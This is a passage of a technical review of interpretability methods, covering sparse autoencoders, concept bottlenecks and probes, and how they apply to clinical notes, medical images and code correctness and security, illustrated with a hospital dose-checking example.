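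El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) combine a dictionary with a fixed list of concepts in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They reserve ten numbers for each listed concept, set them to zero when the concept is absent, and learn the rest. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, this took about 1,500 prompts and 12 minutes on one chip. They could then change a character's hair colour without rewriting the prompt, although other parts of the image sometimes changed too. Somebody still has to state which concepts each input contains, so the method is better suited to editing than to monitoring.

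### Concept bottlenecks and how information leaks past them

A probe reads a model that already exists. A concept bottleneck model has the list built in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, shrink one layer of a network to one number per concept and train each number to match its concept. The rest of the network sees only those numbers:

input → concepts → answer

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts chosen by people, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A radiologist can therefore correct a wrong concept, such as a bone spur that is really a flaw in the image, and see how the answer changes. Koh and colleagues used these models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts and to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes. When they trained the two stages together, the bottleneck model did slightly better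 than a standard network on knees but made more errors on birds, 19.9% against 17.5%. It got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while probes on the standard network got 9.3% wrong. Building concepts into a model can help when it wouldn't otherwise represent them in a form that a simple probe can extract.

Experts must mark the concepts on thousands of training examples, and the hospital can't easily rebuild a large language model around those concepts. It could more realistically train a small separate model to check doses.

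Such a checker might give "the patient is a child" a score of 0.98 when the weight is in kilograms and 0.91 when it is in pounds. A pharmacist would read both scores as "yes", but the second half of the model could use the difference to determine the unit, which researchers call leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They trained a network to score pictures of handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a set with no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The concepts were useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69% because the scores also reflected how much each digit resembled a four or a five.

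Leakage gets worse when the list is incomplete. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts held, but the bottleneck named only two of them. When the two disagree, the third decides, so even a perfect reader of the named concepts can be right only 75% of the time. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above such a limit:

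leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0)

A model that scored 95% here would have a leakage of 20 percentage points. Mahinpei and colleagues' bottleneck separated the two answers almost perfectly, which was possible only by encoding information about the third concept in its scores for the other two.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each number to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too. They add a penalty that, for yes-or-no concepts, grows with the squared distance between the number and a fixed value, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This discourages small variations that could carry extra information.

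A cruder remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests this by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they are meaningless, and retraining. If a model depends on its concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance. The yes-or-no version fell to chance or close to it, while a design that works without human concept labels stayed almost as accurate as before. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a moderate number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about the input. A low leakage score also doesn't prove that a bottleneck works. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with the least leakage scored near zero because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image.

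### What an expert's list leaves out

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. Marking concepts is expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. Asking a language model for a longer list helps only if the missing concepts have names and the model is competent in the specialty. Pharmacists would surely list pounds after the first accident, but they would be much less likely to list "this clinic's form leaves out the unit when a parent weighed the child at home".

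Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on birds with only 22 named attributes. A bottleneck designed to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. Another, which added 500 unnamed numbers, identified 73.3% and predicted the named attributes about as well. During its training, an extra loss penalized wrong answers when the predicted attributes were replaced with the true ones. This encouraged the model to keep using the named attributes, so an expert's corrections still worked.

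This is a good argument if accurate answers are the main need. An overseer has more reason to hesitate, because the additional 26 points come from unnamed numbers, which could encode a shortcut such as recognising the clinic. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general. The hospital could at least run its dose checker again with the unnamed numbers set to their averages, and send the order to a pharmacist if the answer changes.

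*Discover-then-Name* (2024) avoids the expert's list by training an SAE on the vision model CLIP, naming each feature using a large vocabulary, and building a bottleneck from the named features. The names can be no more specific than the words in that vocabulary, so a specialist field would need to supply its own vocabulary.

### Choosing a remedy

If the hospital knows the concept and has examples, it should usually train a probe. For the concept of pounds, the pairs of notes that differ only in the unit would make good training examples. A bottleneck is worth the extra labelling if the hospital is building a narrow model anyway and wants pharmacists to be able to correct the model's intermediate steps.

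If the hospital knows the field but not the specific concepts to look for, it needs a dictionary that covers the field. With hundreds of millions of tokens, an add-on to the general dictionary is the safer choice because it leaves the general features unchanged. If the hospital has only a few documents, it can use retrieval to find more text, and it should keep the original dictionary for everything else. Pharmacists can then review the new features and pick out those that could affect a dose. Once they have labelled examples of one of these concepts, the hospital can train a probe for it.

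Sometimes the hospital doesn't know which field to collect text from and has no examples to label, so it has to rely on a general dictionary and on free-form descriptions of activations. If the dictionary's errors are unusually large on one kind of document, that may be a lead, and the hospital can collect more of those documents and use them to train an add-on. This won't help if the concept is rare everywhere, and the hospital may then learn of it only when something goes wrong.

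## Medicine: expert terms and how far they carry between medical texts

A specialised vocabulary probably has its best chance of success in medicine. Doctors and pharmacists already share official lists of terms, so a label like "hypoglycaemia" means much the same thing in every hospital. Hospitals also employ people who can check the labels, and they have good reason to pay for these checks because confusing two similar drugs or two units can kill a patient.

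Medicine has long official lists of terms. *MedCT* (2025), a project that adapts the international terminology SNOMED CT for AI systems, counts 367,584 concepts and 1,215,543 relationships between them in the May 2024 release. The concepts include diagnoses, procedures and parts of the body. Hospitals use a separate list, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), to record diagnoses and bill for them. Because these lists exist, pharmacists don't have to write a vocabulary from scratch. But an overseer can use the lists to describe a model only if the model's features correspond at least roughly to the entries.

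### Matching features to diagnosis codes

Hospital notes come already labelled with ICD codes, because a trained coder reads the records after each stay and assigns codes to the diagnoses. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) used these codes to test published dictionaries for eleven open Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers took 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, and sorted them by main diagnosis into ICD's 17 broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. For each chapter, they picked the feature that best separated its notes from the rest, then scored that feature on different patients.

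Each feature is scored by its AUC, the chance that a random note from the chapter activates it more strongly than a random note from elsewhere, so guessing gives 0.5. At the best layer, the features scored 0.80–0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70–0.90 in the Gemma models. Probes reached 0.90–0.93 on ten of the eleven models. The researchers also trained a new SAE on a medically fine-tuned model. Its directions for the chapters had an average cosine of 0.835 with those from the existing dictionary. A hospital would therefore gain little from its own dictionary for distinctions as broad as heart disease versus lung disease.

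A pharmacist needs much finer distinctions than chapters provide. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used chapters partly because they doubted that the models would represent thousands of specific codes separately. Some codes are also unreliable because hospitals copy them from earlier visits or add them for billing. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare and specific concepts.

The matching features also responded poorly to the official names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten best features for each chapter, all of which were active on full notes. In the Qwen models, only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction". Fewer than one was active on notes from the neighbouring chapter, and almost none on sentences about sport or food. They conclude that the features respond to the clinical situation, not its vocabulary. If so,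 an overseer needs notes about patients with the condition to find these features, and can't just type in terms from the list, roughly as Templeton and colleagues did for London's boroughs.

Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, worked with individual codes but used a much smaller model, a clinical text model with 110 million parameters that assigns ICD codes to notes. Researchers usually explain such a model by highlighting the words that mattered most for a code. Sometimes these are filler words, such as "and" for a wound infection after surgery. Wu, Wu and Sun used an SAE to split the activations on these words into features, and listed the ten codes that each feature affected most.

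For 91% of the highlighted filler words, the right code was on the list of at least one strongly active feature. The model had apparently stored information about the surrounding passage at filler words such as "and", which the highlighting alone could not reveal. But each feature's list had ten codes, which makes this an easy test, and random features passed it 37% of the time.

Results with medical readers were weaker. A physician and a medical trainee saw five words in context, four that strongly activated a feature and one chosen at random, and tried to pick out the random one. They succeeded on 49% and 56% of attempts for features from two types of SAE, compared with 44% for random features. With about 100 attempts for each method, differences this small could be due to chance.

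Wu and colleagues also found that their features were coarser than the codes. When they turned up one feature at a time, 928 features changed the model's decision on 3,449 codes, or at least 3.7 codes per feature on average. *Glyph* (2026), which presents a system for finding patterns in clinical data, describes the opposite problem, that standard TopK SAEs tend to learn only narrow features and neglect broader clinical concepts. To address this, its SAE has nested sections, the smallest of which must learn coarse concepts while larger ones add detail. The SAE's design therefore seems to strongly affect how specific the features are, and nothing in ordinary training makes them follow a medical hierarchy.

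Nobody seems to have matched a language model's features directly to SNOMED CT. A one-to-one match is unlikely at current dictionary sizes. *Glyph*'s dictionary has 8,192 features, about one for every 45 SNOMED CT concepts. A dictionary with a million features, like O'Neill and colleagues' largest, would still favour frequent patterns over rare diseases.

SNOMED CT could still be useful for testing. Many of its relationships record that one concept is a kind of another, as bacterial pneumonia is of pneumonia. A feature for pneumonia should be active on notes about bacterial pneumonia, and if it isn't, the overseer has found a case of absorption. The terminology would supply a great many such pairs without extra work from pharmacists, though someone would still need suitable notes.

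### Reusing labels on other medical texts

A label can describe a feature well in one kind of medical text and badly in another. Bouchacourt and Brison measured this at the health technology company Doctolib in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026). They studied three text embedders, which turn each question or passage into a single vector so that a search system can find passages similar to a question. The three are BGE, a general embedder; MedEmbed, which is BGE with further training on clinical text; and a commercial embedder from Google's Gemini family.

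The researchers trained SAEs on a collection called CURE, which has 244,600 passages from the biomedical literature and 2,000 questions from ten medical disciplines. They minimised

loss = reconstruction error + λ × retrieval loss

where the retrieval loss is low if a question's features resemble those of a relevant passage more than those of other passages. This second term protects the details that the search depends on. The main dictionary for BGE had 3,072 features, 64 of them active on each text.

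MedGemma, an open medical language model from Google, wrote a label for each feature from the five passages and five questions that activated it most, along with two passages that didn't activate it. MedGemma also scored the labels by using each one to estimate the probability that the feature was active on a new text. The researchers measured the correlation between these estimates and the truth, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. MedGemma wrote the labels once, from CURE, and the researchers reused them unchanged on five collections that weren't in the SAE's training data.

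| Collection | Texts | Correlation for BGE |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | Biomedical literature | 0.44 |
| MIRIAD | Medical articles | 0.33 |
| Bioinformatics | Online questions, web pages and Wikipedia | 0.29 |
| Medical Sciences | Online questions, web pages and Wikipedia | 0.29 |
| NFCorpus | Nutrition questions, mostly research papers | 0.26 |
| Biology | Online questions, web pages and Wikipedia | 0.23 |

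Bouchacourt and Brison emphasise that every correlation is positive, so the labels keep some of their meaning. The labels also did better than labels for the embedder's original numbers, which reached only 0.21 on CURE and 0.05 on Biology. But medicine is evidently not one domain for this purpose, since the labels lost about a quarter of their predictive strength on MIRIAD, whose medical articles resemble CURE's, and about 40% on nutrition.

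It is also hard to predict which texts the labels will work less well on. The nutrition collection, like CURE, comes mostly from research papers, yet the labels worked slightly less well on it than on Medical Sciences, whose questions come from an online forum. None of the six collections consists of hospital notes, with their abbreviations and missing units. A pharmacy that downloaded a medical dictionary would have to score the dictionary's labels again on its own notes.

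Better wording would probably fix only part of the loss, because the directions themselves are less reliable on unfamiliar text. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took directions found in discharge summaries and applied them to questions written by patients, without using any labels. In the Qwen models, the directions kept 45–86% of their advantage over guessing. A direction with an AUC of 0.90 on hospital notes would therefore fall to between 0.68 and 0.84.

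Human readers did much better in Bouchacourt and Brison's study, but on an easier task. Five clinicians read 30 pairs of a label and a passage, and rated how likely the feature was to be active. Their average rating was right for 27 of the 30, and all three mistakes were active features rated inactive. However, the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, out of roughly 2,400. The result therefore shows that clinicians can understand the best labels, but not that they would understand a typical one. The average of five ratings is also usually more accurate than a single rating, and a hospital will rarely have five pharmacists reading the same label.

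### A medical model against a general one

MedEmbed's extra clinical training did not help it. On CURE, it scored 52.5 out of 100 on a standard measure of search quality that rewards placing relevant passages near the top, while the general BGE scored 53.1. It was slightly worse than BGE on some of the other five collections and clearly worse on the rest. Its SAE features were no easier to label than BGE's, with a correlation of 0.44 for both on CURE.

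One possible reason is that MedEmbed was trained on a different kind of medical text. Only 2.6% of its 27,585 clinical training passages shared eight or more consecutive tokens with CURE, and the shared pieces were mostly stock phrases such as "the patient was admitted to the hospital". A hospital therefore shouldn't choose a model or a dictionary because its name sounds medical, though a comparison of only two models doesn't show that medical training is useless.

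The same applies to the model that reads the labels. The general Gemma 3 4B predicted activity from MedGemma's labels better than MedGemma did on five of the six collections. At least at this size, a general model can use medical labels about as well as a medical model.

With 64 active features, the SAE trained on CURE raised BGE's search score on CURE from 53.1 to 57.1 but lowered its scores on all five other collections, including a drop from 77.2 to 68.8 on MIRIAD. At each sparse setting, the smallest dictionary matched or beat the larger ones on nearly every collection.

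### A search that overlooked newborns

One of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples shows how a readable vocabulary can help even when its labels are imperfect. The question was which laboratory tests newborns need while taking oral retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A, and how often. The search ranked a passage about acne patients fourth, although it did not mention children. It ranked the passage with the answer, from a review of a rare skin disease, 23rd. That passage recommends blood lipid and liver tests at the start, after one month and then every three months.

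To find out why, one can multiply each feature's strength in the question by its strength in the passage, which gives the feature's contribution to the passage's score.

| Feature | Passage on acne | Passage with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.056 | 0 |
| Retinoids | 0.150 | 0.099 |
| Surveillance | 0.050 | 0 |
| Infant health | 0 | 0.044 |
| Sum | 0.256 | 0.143 |

These four features make up about half of the acne passage's score and a third of the score of the passage with the answer. The acne passage repeats words about laboratories and monitoring, whereas the passage with the answer names the tests without using those words. Only "infant health" favoured the right passage, and the other three features outweighed it. A pharmacist could see from this table that the search had nearly ignored the patient's age. An engineer could then give "infant health" more weight, or require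 it to be active whenever a question concerns a newborn.

The labels can also mislead. In another of the examples, a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life activates a feature labelled "pandemic impact". The feature probably responds to the effects of illness on people's lives more generally, and the passages MedGemma used to write the label may have been about a pandemic.

### X-rays and scans

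Radiology has an unusual advantage because hospitals already store a specialist's written report with most images. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) uses these reports to label the features of an SAE for chest X-rays. A language model labels each feature by reading the reports on the images that activate it most. A language model then drafts a report on a new X-ray from the labels of its active features.

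The labels therefore use radiologists' terms. But a report describes everything notable in an image, and the feature may respond to only part of the image. If patients with fluid around the lungs often have a drainage tube, the reports will mention both, and the language model may label a tube feature "fluid around the lungs". Pairs of images that differ only in the tube would expose the mistake, as in Klotz and colleagues' tests on birds.

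Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, likewise applied SAEs to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They used MedGemma to name the SAE features, which they found easier to interpret and more specific than MedCLIP's original numbers.

In another comparison, the medical model again had no clear advantage over the general one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its SAEs explained up to 94% of the variance in radiology image models, and that ten features preserved up to 87.8% of task performance. It also found concepts for abdominal CT scans in DINOv3, a general image model, that were missing from BiomedParse, a biomedical one. An overseer would have been wrong in this case to assume that the medical model had the richer medical vocabulary.

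*Glyph* uses separate feature dictionaries for images, reports and laboratory results, then joins the three lists of features into one description of the patient. The hospital could do something similar with notes and programs, although similar labels in different parts of the list might still refer to different things.

### Whether clinicians decide better

Clear concepts are useful to a hospital only if they improve decisions, and there is little good evidence on whether they do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Only six used concept-based explanations, and most of the others highlighted parts of the image. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of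 bias.

The largest relevant experiment with specialists found a small benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. The dermatologists first saw only the AI system's diagnosis, and later saw it alongside a visual characteristic that dermatologists use, marked on the image. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or less than half an additional correct diagnosis per person. Accuracy improved for 34 of the dermatologists and fell for 20.

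Everyone judged the same images twice and saw the explanations only the second time, so practice could account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely because studies in radiology suggest that doctors remember few of the images they have seen. An earlier study by the same group, which displayed every characteristic the system predicted, found no significant gain. The newer study displayed only the characteristic predicted with the most confidence, but its system was also more accurate, so the shorter explanations may not be the reason for the improvement.

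The system predicts the diagnosis and the characteristics shown to the dermatologists through separate outputs, whereas a concept bottleneck would derive the diagnosis from the characteristics. A characteristic may therefore be present in the image and convincing to a dermatologist without having influenced the diagnosis. It could still help the dermatologist, but an overseer couldn't treat it as the basis for the system's diagnosis.

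*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole et al., 2026) separated the effect of concepts from that of AI advice in general, though its 705 participants were not clinicians. People telling two sparrow species apart were right 73% of the time without help, 79% with the model's answer, 82% when they also saw its concepts, and 83% when they could correct those concepts. The last two results were not significantly better than the result with the answer alone. Participants who corrected at least one concept reached 86%, which was just significantly better, but they may also have been more careful people.

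When Bogani and colleagues used fraudulent emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, being able to correct the concepts gave people no overall advantage. Seeing the concepts did help when the model was wrong. People who saw them answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. The researchers conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to verify and people make the effort to correct them.

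Correcting a medical model's concepts can, in principle, make its diagnoses much more accurate. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) simulated a clinician who corrects every wrong concept in a cancer-imaging model. The AUC for diagnosis rose by 0.139 for lung nodules, but only 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses. A real clinician's corrections would help less, because the simulation assumed perfect knowledge of which concepts were wrong.

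Explanations can also make clinicians too trusting. Only six of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested for this, and two found that explanations made the problem worse. In one, clinicians accepted 86% of the system's answers on cases chosen because the system was wrong. Another found that more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy.

Errors are easier to check in the pharmacy than in a clinic judging ambiguous images, because a pharmacist can often confirm the unit of a weight from the note or with a phone call. But about a third of Bogani and colleagues' participants who could correct concepts never did so. Requiring the pharmacist to confirm the unit before the screen displays a dose would be safer than showing "kilograms" beside the dose and relying on someone to notice a mistake.

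## Code: a general dictionary checked against tests

Programmers can often check whether a label fits a program by running it, whereas doctors can disagree about whether a label fits a clinical note. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) studies code partly because unit tests need no human judge. These tests run a program on known inputs and compare its answers with the right ones. For the pharmacy's dose program, a test could enter a weight of 40 pounds and expect a dose of about 272 milligrams. If a feature's label is "this program will be wrong", an overseer can test a few hundred programs and count how often the label is right.

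Code should also suit a general dictionary because general training data contains so much of it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens with source code as one of its three broad categories. An SAE gives its entries to frequent patterns, so a general dictionary is less likely to have an entry for pounds in clinical notes than for lists or error messages. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) uses a dictionary trained on the Pile, and its top-ranked features include ones for access modifiers, upload processes, and requests and errors in programming.

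However, a failed test doesn't show which concept the model got wrong, and tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. For example, a program that calculates doses but mishandles pounds would pass every test written in kilograms.

### Filtering a general dictionary

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, checked general features against tests. They gave the open model Gemma-2-2b problems from MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python exercises. Each prompt contained a problem description, three tests and a line inviting the solution, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all three tests. They took ready-made Gemma Scope dictionaries for all 26 layers and read the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

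They first dropped every feature that was active on more than 2% of a sample from the Pile. This removes features for general language, but it would keep rare features unrelated to code, such as one for mononucleosis. They then picked out the code features by ranking the rest on how differently they respond to problems the model goes on to solve and problems it goes on to fail. This produces a small code vocabulary from a general one and requires only a set of problems with tests. The hospital could do the same for clinical notes, using the pairs that differ only in the unit. Because the Pile contains code, the 2% filter could discard a feature that is active on nearly every program.

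Tahimic and Cheng ranked the features in two ways. To find features that predict failure, they used

t = (mean strength on failures − mean strength on successes) / standard error of the difference

and counted only the prompts on which the feature was active. To find features for steering, they took the share of one group that activated the feature minus the share of the other group.

With more than 400,000 features to choose from, the highest t would be around 4.5 by luck alone. The best feature for predicting failure had a t of 5.7 and the best for predicting success had 5.1, so luck could account for much of these scores, especially the second. To guard against this, the researchers chose features on half of the problems and tested them on another 40%.

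Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, use a gentler filter. They multiply each feature's strength by

log(N / (1 + n))

where N is the number of items they are comparing and n is the number that activate the feature, and they replace negative weights with zero. Among 1,000 items, a feature active on all of them gets a weight of 0, one active on 99 gets 2.3, and one active on 9 gets 4.6.

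Their task was to match items between systems, such as the same theorem written for two different proof checkers, by comparing features from Gemma-2-9B. Without the weights, features active on more than 1% of the Pile's tokens accounted for 56–91% of the similarity between correct matches. One of these features, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", was active on 99% of tokens. With the weights, their share fell to 0–6%. On one pair of proof checkers, the matching score (the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer) rose from 0.49 to 0.90.

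Filtering common features helps a lot in some fields, but it did little for programs. Across seven programming languages, the filtered features scored 0.464. Simple word matching scored slightly higher, at 0.468, because a program often keeps its variable names when someone translates it into another language.

### An alarm that nearly always fires

Tahimic and Cheng report that their error feature had a precision of 0.703, a recall of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.821. They call this reliable and suggest using the feature to flag programs for review. But its AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the medical studies) was only about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5.

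The two results are compatible because most of the programs were wrong. The model solved 29.9% of the problems, so 70.1% of its programs failed. An alarm that fires on every program has a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) = 0.824

This is slightly better than the feature. The published rates all fit a test set of 388 problems, of which the model failed 272 and solved 116, so it is possible to work out what the alarm did:

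| Alarm | Wrong programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error feature | 268 of 272 | 113 of 116 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Fires every time | 272 of 272 | 116 of 116 | 0.701 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Success feature below its threshold | 103 of 272 | 20 of 116 | 0.837 | 0.379 | 0.522 |

A developer who relied on the error feature would skip reviewing seven programs, four of which would be wrong. The AUROC suggests that the feature holds some information, but the threshold makes little use of it. When most cases are positive, a threshold that flags nearly everything can score a high F1.

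The last row of the table uses the success feature as an alarm that fires when the feature is weak. Tahimic and Cheng consider this feature a failure because its F1 for finding correct programs was only 0.504. However, labeling every program correct would score 0.460, so the success feature beats its baseline, unlike the error feature. Programs failed 84% of the time when the success feature was weak, compared with 64% otherwise. This makes the alarm modestly useful to a team that can review only a third of its programs, even though its F1 is by far the worst in the table.

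These numbers don't support the researchers' conclusion that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness. Comparing F1 scores can't establish this difference either, because the baseline F1 is 0.824 for finding errors and 0.460 for finding correct programs.

The same problem affects their result at high temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1.4, the error feature's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986, which Tahimic and Cheng take as a sign that errors stay detectable. A detector that flagged every program would also reach 0.986 if about 97% of the programs failed. They give no failure rate at temperature 1.4, but a small model writing code almost at random could well fail that often. The success feature got worse over the same range, as expected when fewer programs are correct.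 AUROC is better for such comparisons because it doesn't depend on the share of failures.

The error feature also had an F1 of 0.772 on the chat version of the model, which solved 38.4% of the problems. Flagging every solution as incorrect would score 0.762. The researchers treat any F1 above 0.75 as reliable, but flagging every solution would exceed that threshold for both models.

### What steering fixed and broke

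Tahimic and Cheng next tested whether a feature could change the model's code. They chose a layer-16 feature that was active more often on problems the model solved, and added 29 times its direction to the model's activations. This fixed 11 of the wrong programs (4.04%) but broke 17 of the correct ones (14.66%), so the number of correct programs fell from 116 to 110.

The proposed remedy is to steer only when the error feature predicts a failure. But that feature flagged all but three of the correct programs, so at least 14 of the 17 that steering broke would still break. The success feature might do better. If the fixes and breakages were spread evenly, steering only the programs it didn't mark as correct would fix about four and break about three.

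Permanently removing the steering direction from the model broke 97 of the 116 correct programs, while removing a control feature from layer 1 broke 22. The damaged outputs included comments and empty strings, so the direction seems necessary for writing code at all, and an overseer who labelled it "correct code" would be claiming too much.

Steering towards errors failed more obviously. Ranking features by test results had picked out one that was active 20 percentage points more often on failures, but it was a feature for the number eight. Turning it up made the model repeat the digit 8, and the words it promoted most were variations of "eight".

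### Probes for correctness and bugs

A probe can predict failure much better than these features do. Di Cicco trained one on the newer open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using 444 tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and, again, only the last token of the prompt. It reached an AUC of 0.881, and still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco removed everything that prompt length could predict linearly. The models and problems are different, so these results aren't directly comparable with those for Tahimic and Cheng's feature, but its AUROC of 0.6 looks poor given that prompt length alone reached 0.657 in Di Cicco's test.

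The probe may mostly be detecting task difficulty, since the tasks range from easy to hard. It would still make a good alarm, but it should then be labeled "difficult problem". Because the signal is taken before any code is written, it also can't show which line has a bug. *On LLMs Internal Representation of Code Correctness* instead uses a representation of correctness to choose among candidate programs. On four models, this method ranked the programs better than the models' own probabilities or stated confidence did, without running any tests.

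Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, looked for bugs in finished code. They ran general dictionaries for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, on buggy Java functions and their repaired versions, then trained a simple classifier on the features that changed most. The best F1 scores on three datasets were 0.89, 0.76 and 0.67.

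Half of the functions in each dataset are buggy, so always answering "buggy" scores 0.667. The classifier clearly beat this baseline on two datasets but barely beat it on the third. The 0.89 comes from the smallest dataset, with 90 bugs, which leaves only about 36 functions for testing. Melo and colleagues chose features by the size of the change and ignored its direction, so a feature that rises after half of the repairs and falls after the rest could rank highly. They warn that the features may reflect superficial patterns, citing Heap and colleagues' work on random models.

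### Security flaws

Unit tests are not enough to check security because an insecure program may do everything its user asked. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) therefore supplemented unit tests with two static analysers, which search code for known weaknesses. They found a security direction from pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, using the same subtraction of averages that gave the refusal direction. The direction settled after about 50 pairs. They then added it to each model's activations while the model completed 91 programs.

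| Model | Passes tests | Passes tests and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 75.9% → 78.8% | 49.7% → 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, code | 80.3% → 84.4% | 52.8% → 60.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B, code | 68.1% → 65.7% | 42.1% → 48.2% |

These gains are more convincing than those from Tahimic and Cheng's steering, because the last column counts a program only if it both works and is secure. A security rating alone can be misleading. When the researchers began each prompt to the code model StarCoder2 with a comment about security, the analysers rated 82% of its programs secure, but only 20% passed the tests. The model often wrote only comments, which contain no security holes.

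The general model Llama 3.1 8B also separated kinds of flaw, such as careless memory handling and unchecked input, into fairly distinct groups of activations, so a model doesn't have to specialise in code to represent these differences. But specialising may change how the concepts relate. The directions for security and correctness were nearly unrelated in the two general Llama models, with cosines of 0.02 and 0.09, and closer in the three code models, at 0.19 to 0.44. A monitor for buggy code would therefore be a poor substitute for a security monitor, especially in a general model.

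Other recent work finds that models hold usable information about security. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) corrects the model's output with vectors that distinguish vulnerable from secure code. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) reports fewer vulnerabilities and more correct programs after steering attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. But such vectors, like probes, don't show whether a general dictionary has a readable entry for a flaw.

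### Concepts shared between programming languages

Python and Java mostly share one vocabulary, at least for security. A general vocabulary would be much less attractive if each language needed its own. In the five models Wendlinger and colleagues studied, the security directions from Python and C++ had cosines of 0.85 to 0.95, and those from Python and Java 0.58 to 0.88. The researchers used the Python direction for all their steering, including on C++ programs.

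Findings on individual neurons are more mixed. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found neurons specific to most programming languages in Llama 3.1, but none for Java or C#, which closely resemble other languages. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found both specialised and universal neurons, with shared concepts in the middle layers. An overseer who wants one vocabulary for several programming languages should therefore probably start with a dictionary for a middle layer.

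*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports signals of correctness that hold across Python, Java and C++. The researchers used general transcoders, relatives of SAEs that reproduce what part of a layer computes, on Gemma-2-2B-it. For each line of code, they traced how the features influenced the model's output and trained a classifier on the shape of the resulting network of influences. But the labels were GPT-4o's judgments of each line, so the classifier learned to predict those judgments, and the study didn't use the main advantage of working with code, which is that tests can check it.

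One of their measures could help test how complete the general vocabulary is. It is the ratio of the influence that flows through the transcoder's errors to the influence that flows through its features. If that ratio were consistently higher on incorrect lines of code, the vocabulary would be least complete where an overseer most needed it.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains a dictionary on code and compares it with a general one. Wendlinger and colleagues compare general models with code models. Yang and colleagues compare a general dictionary, which scored 0.464 on matching programs, with a random one, which scored 0.417. That is a small advantage for a dictionary that should cover code well, and the comparison doesn't show whether training on code would increase it.

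Researchers could compare the two approaches directly with fairly little effort by training two dictionaries of the same size on the same layer of one model, one from broad text and one from code. They could then write pairs of programs that differ in a single fault, such as a missing conversion from pounds, and run tests to confirm that only one program in each pair fails. The better dictionary would be the one whose features more reliably distinguish the faulty program from the working one in new pairs. The results should also include the score of an alarm that always fires, for comparison. Kissane and colleagues' work on refusal suggests that the choice of training text could matter even for a concept the model represents clearly.

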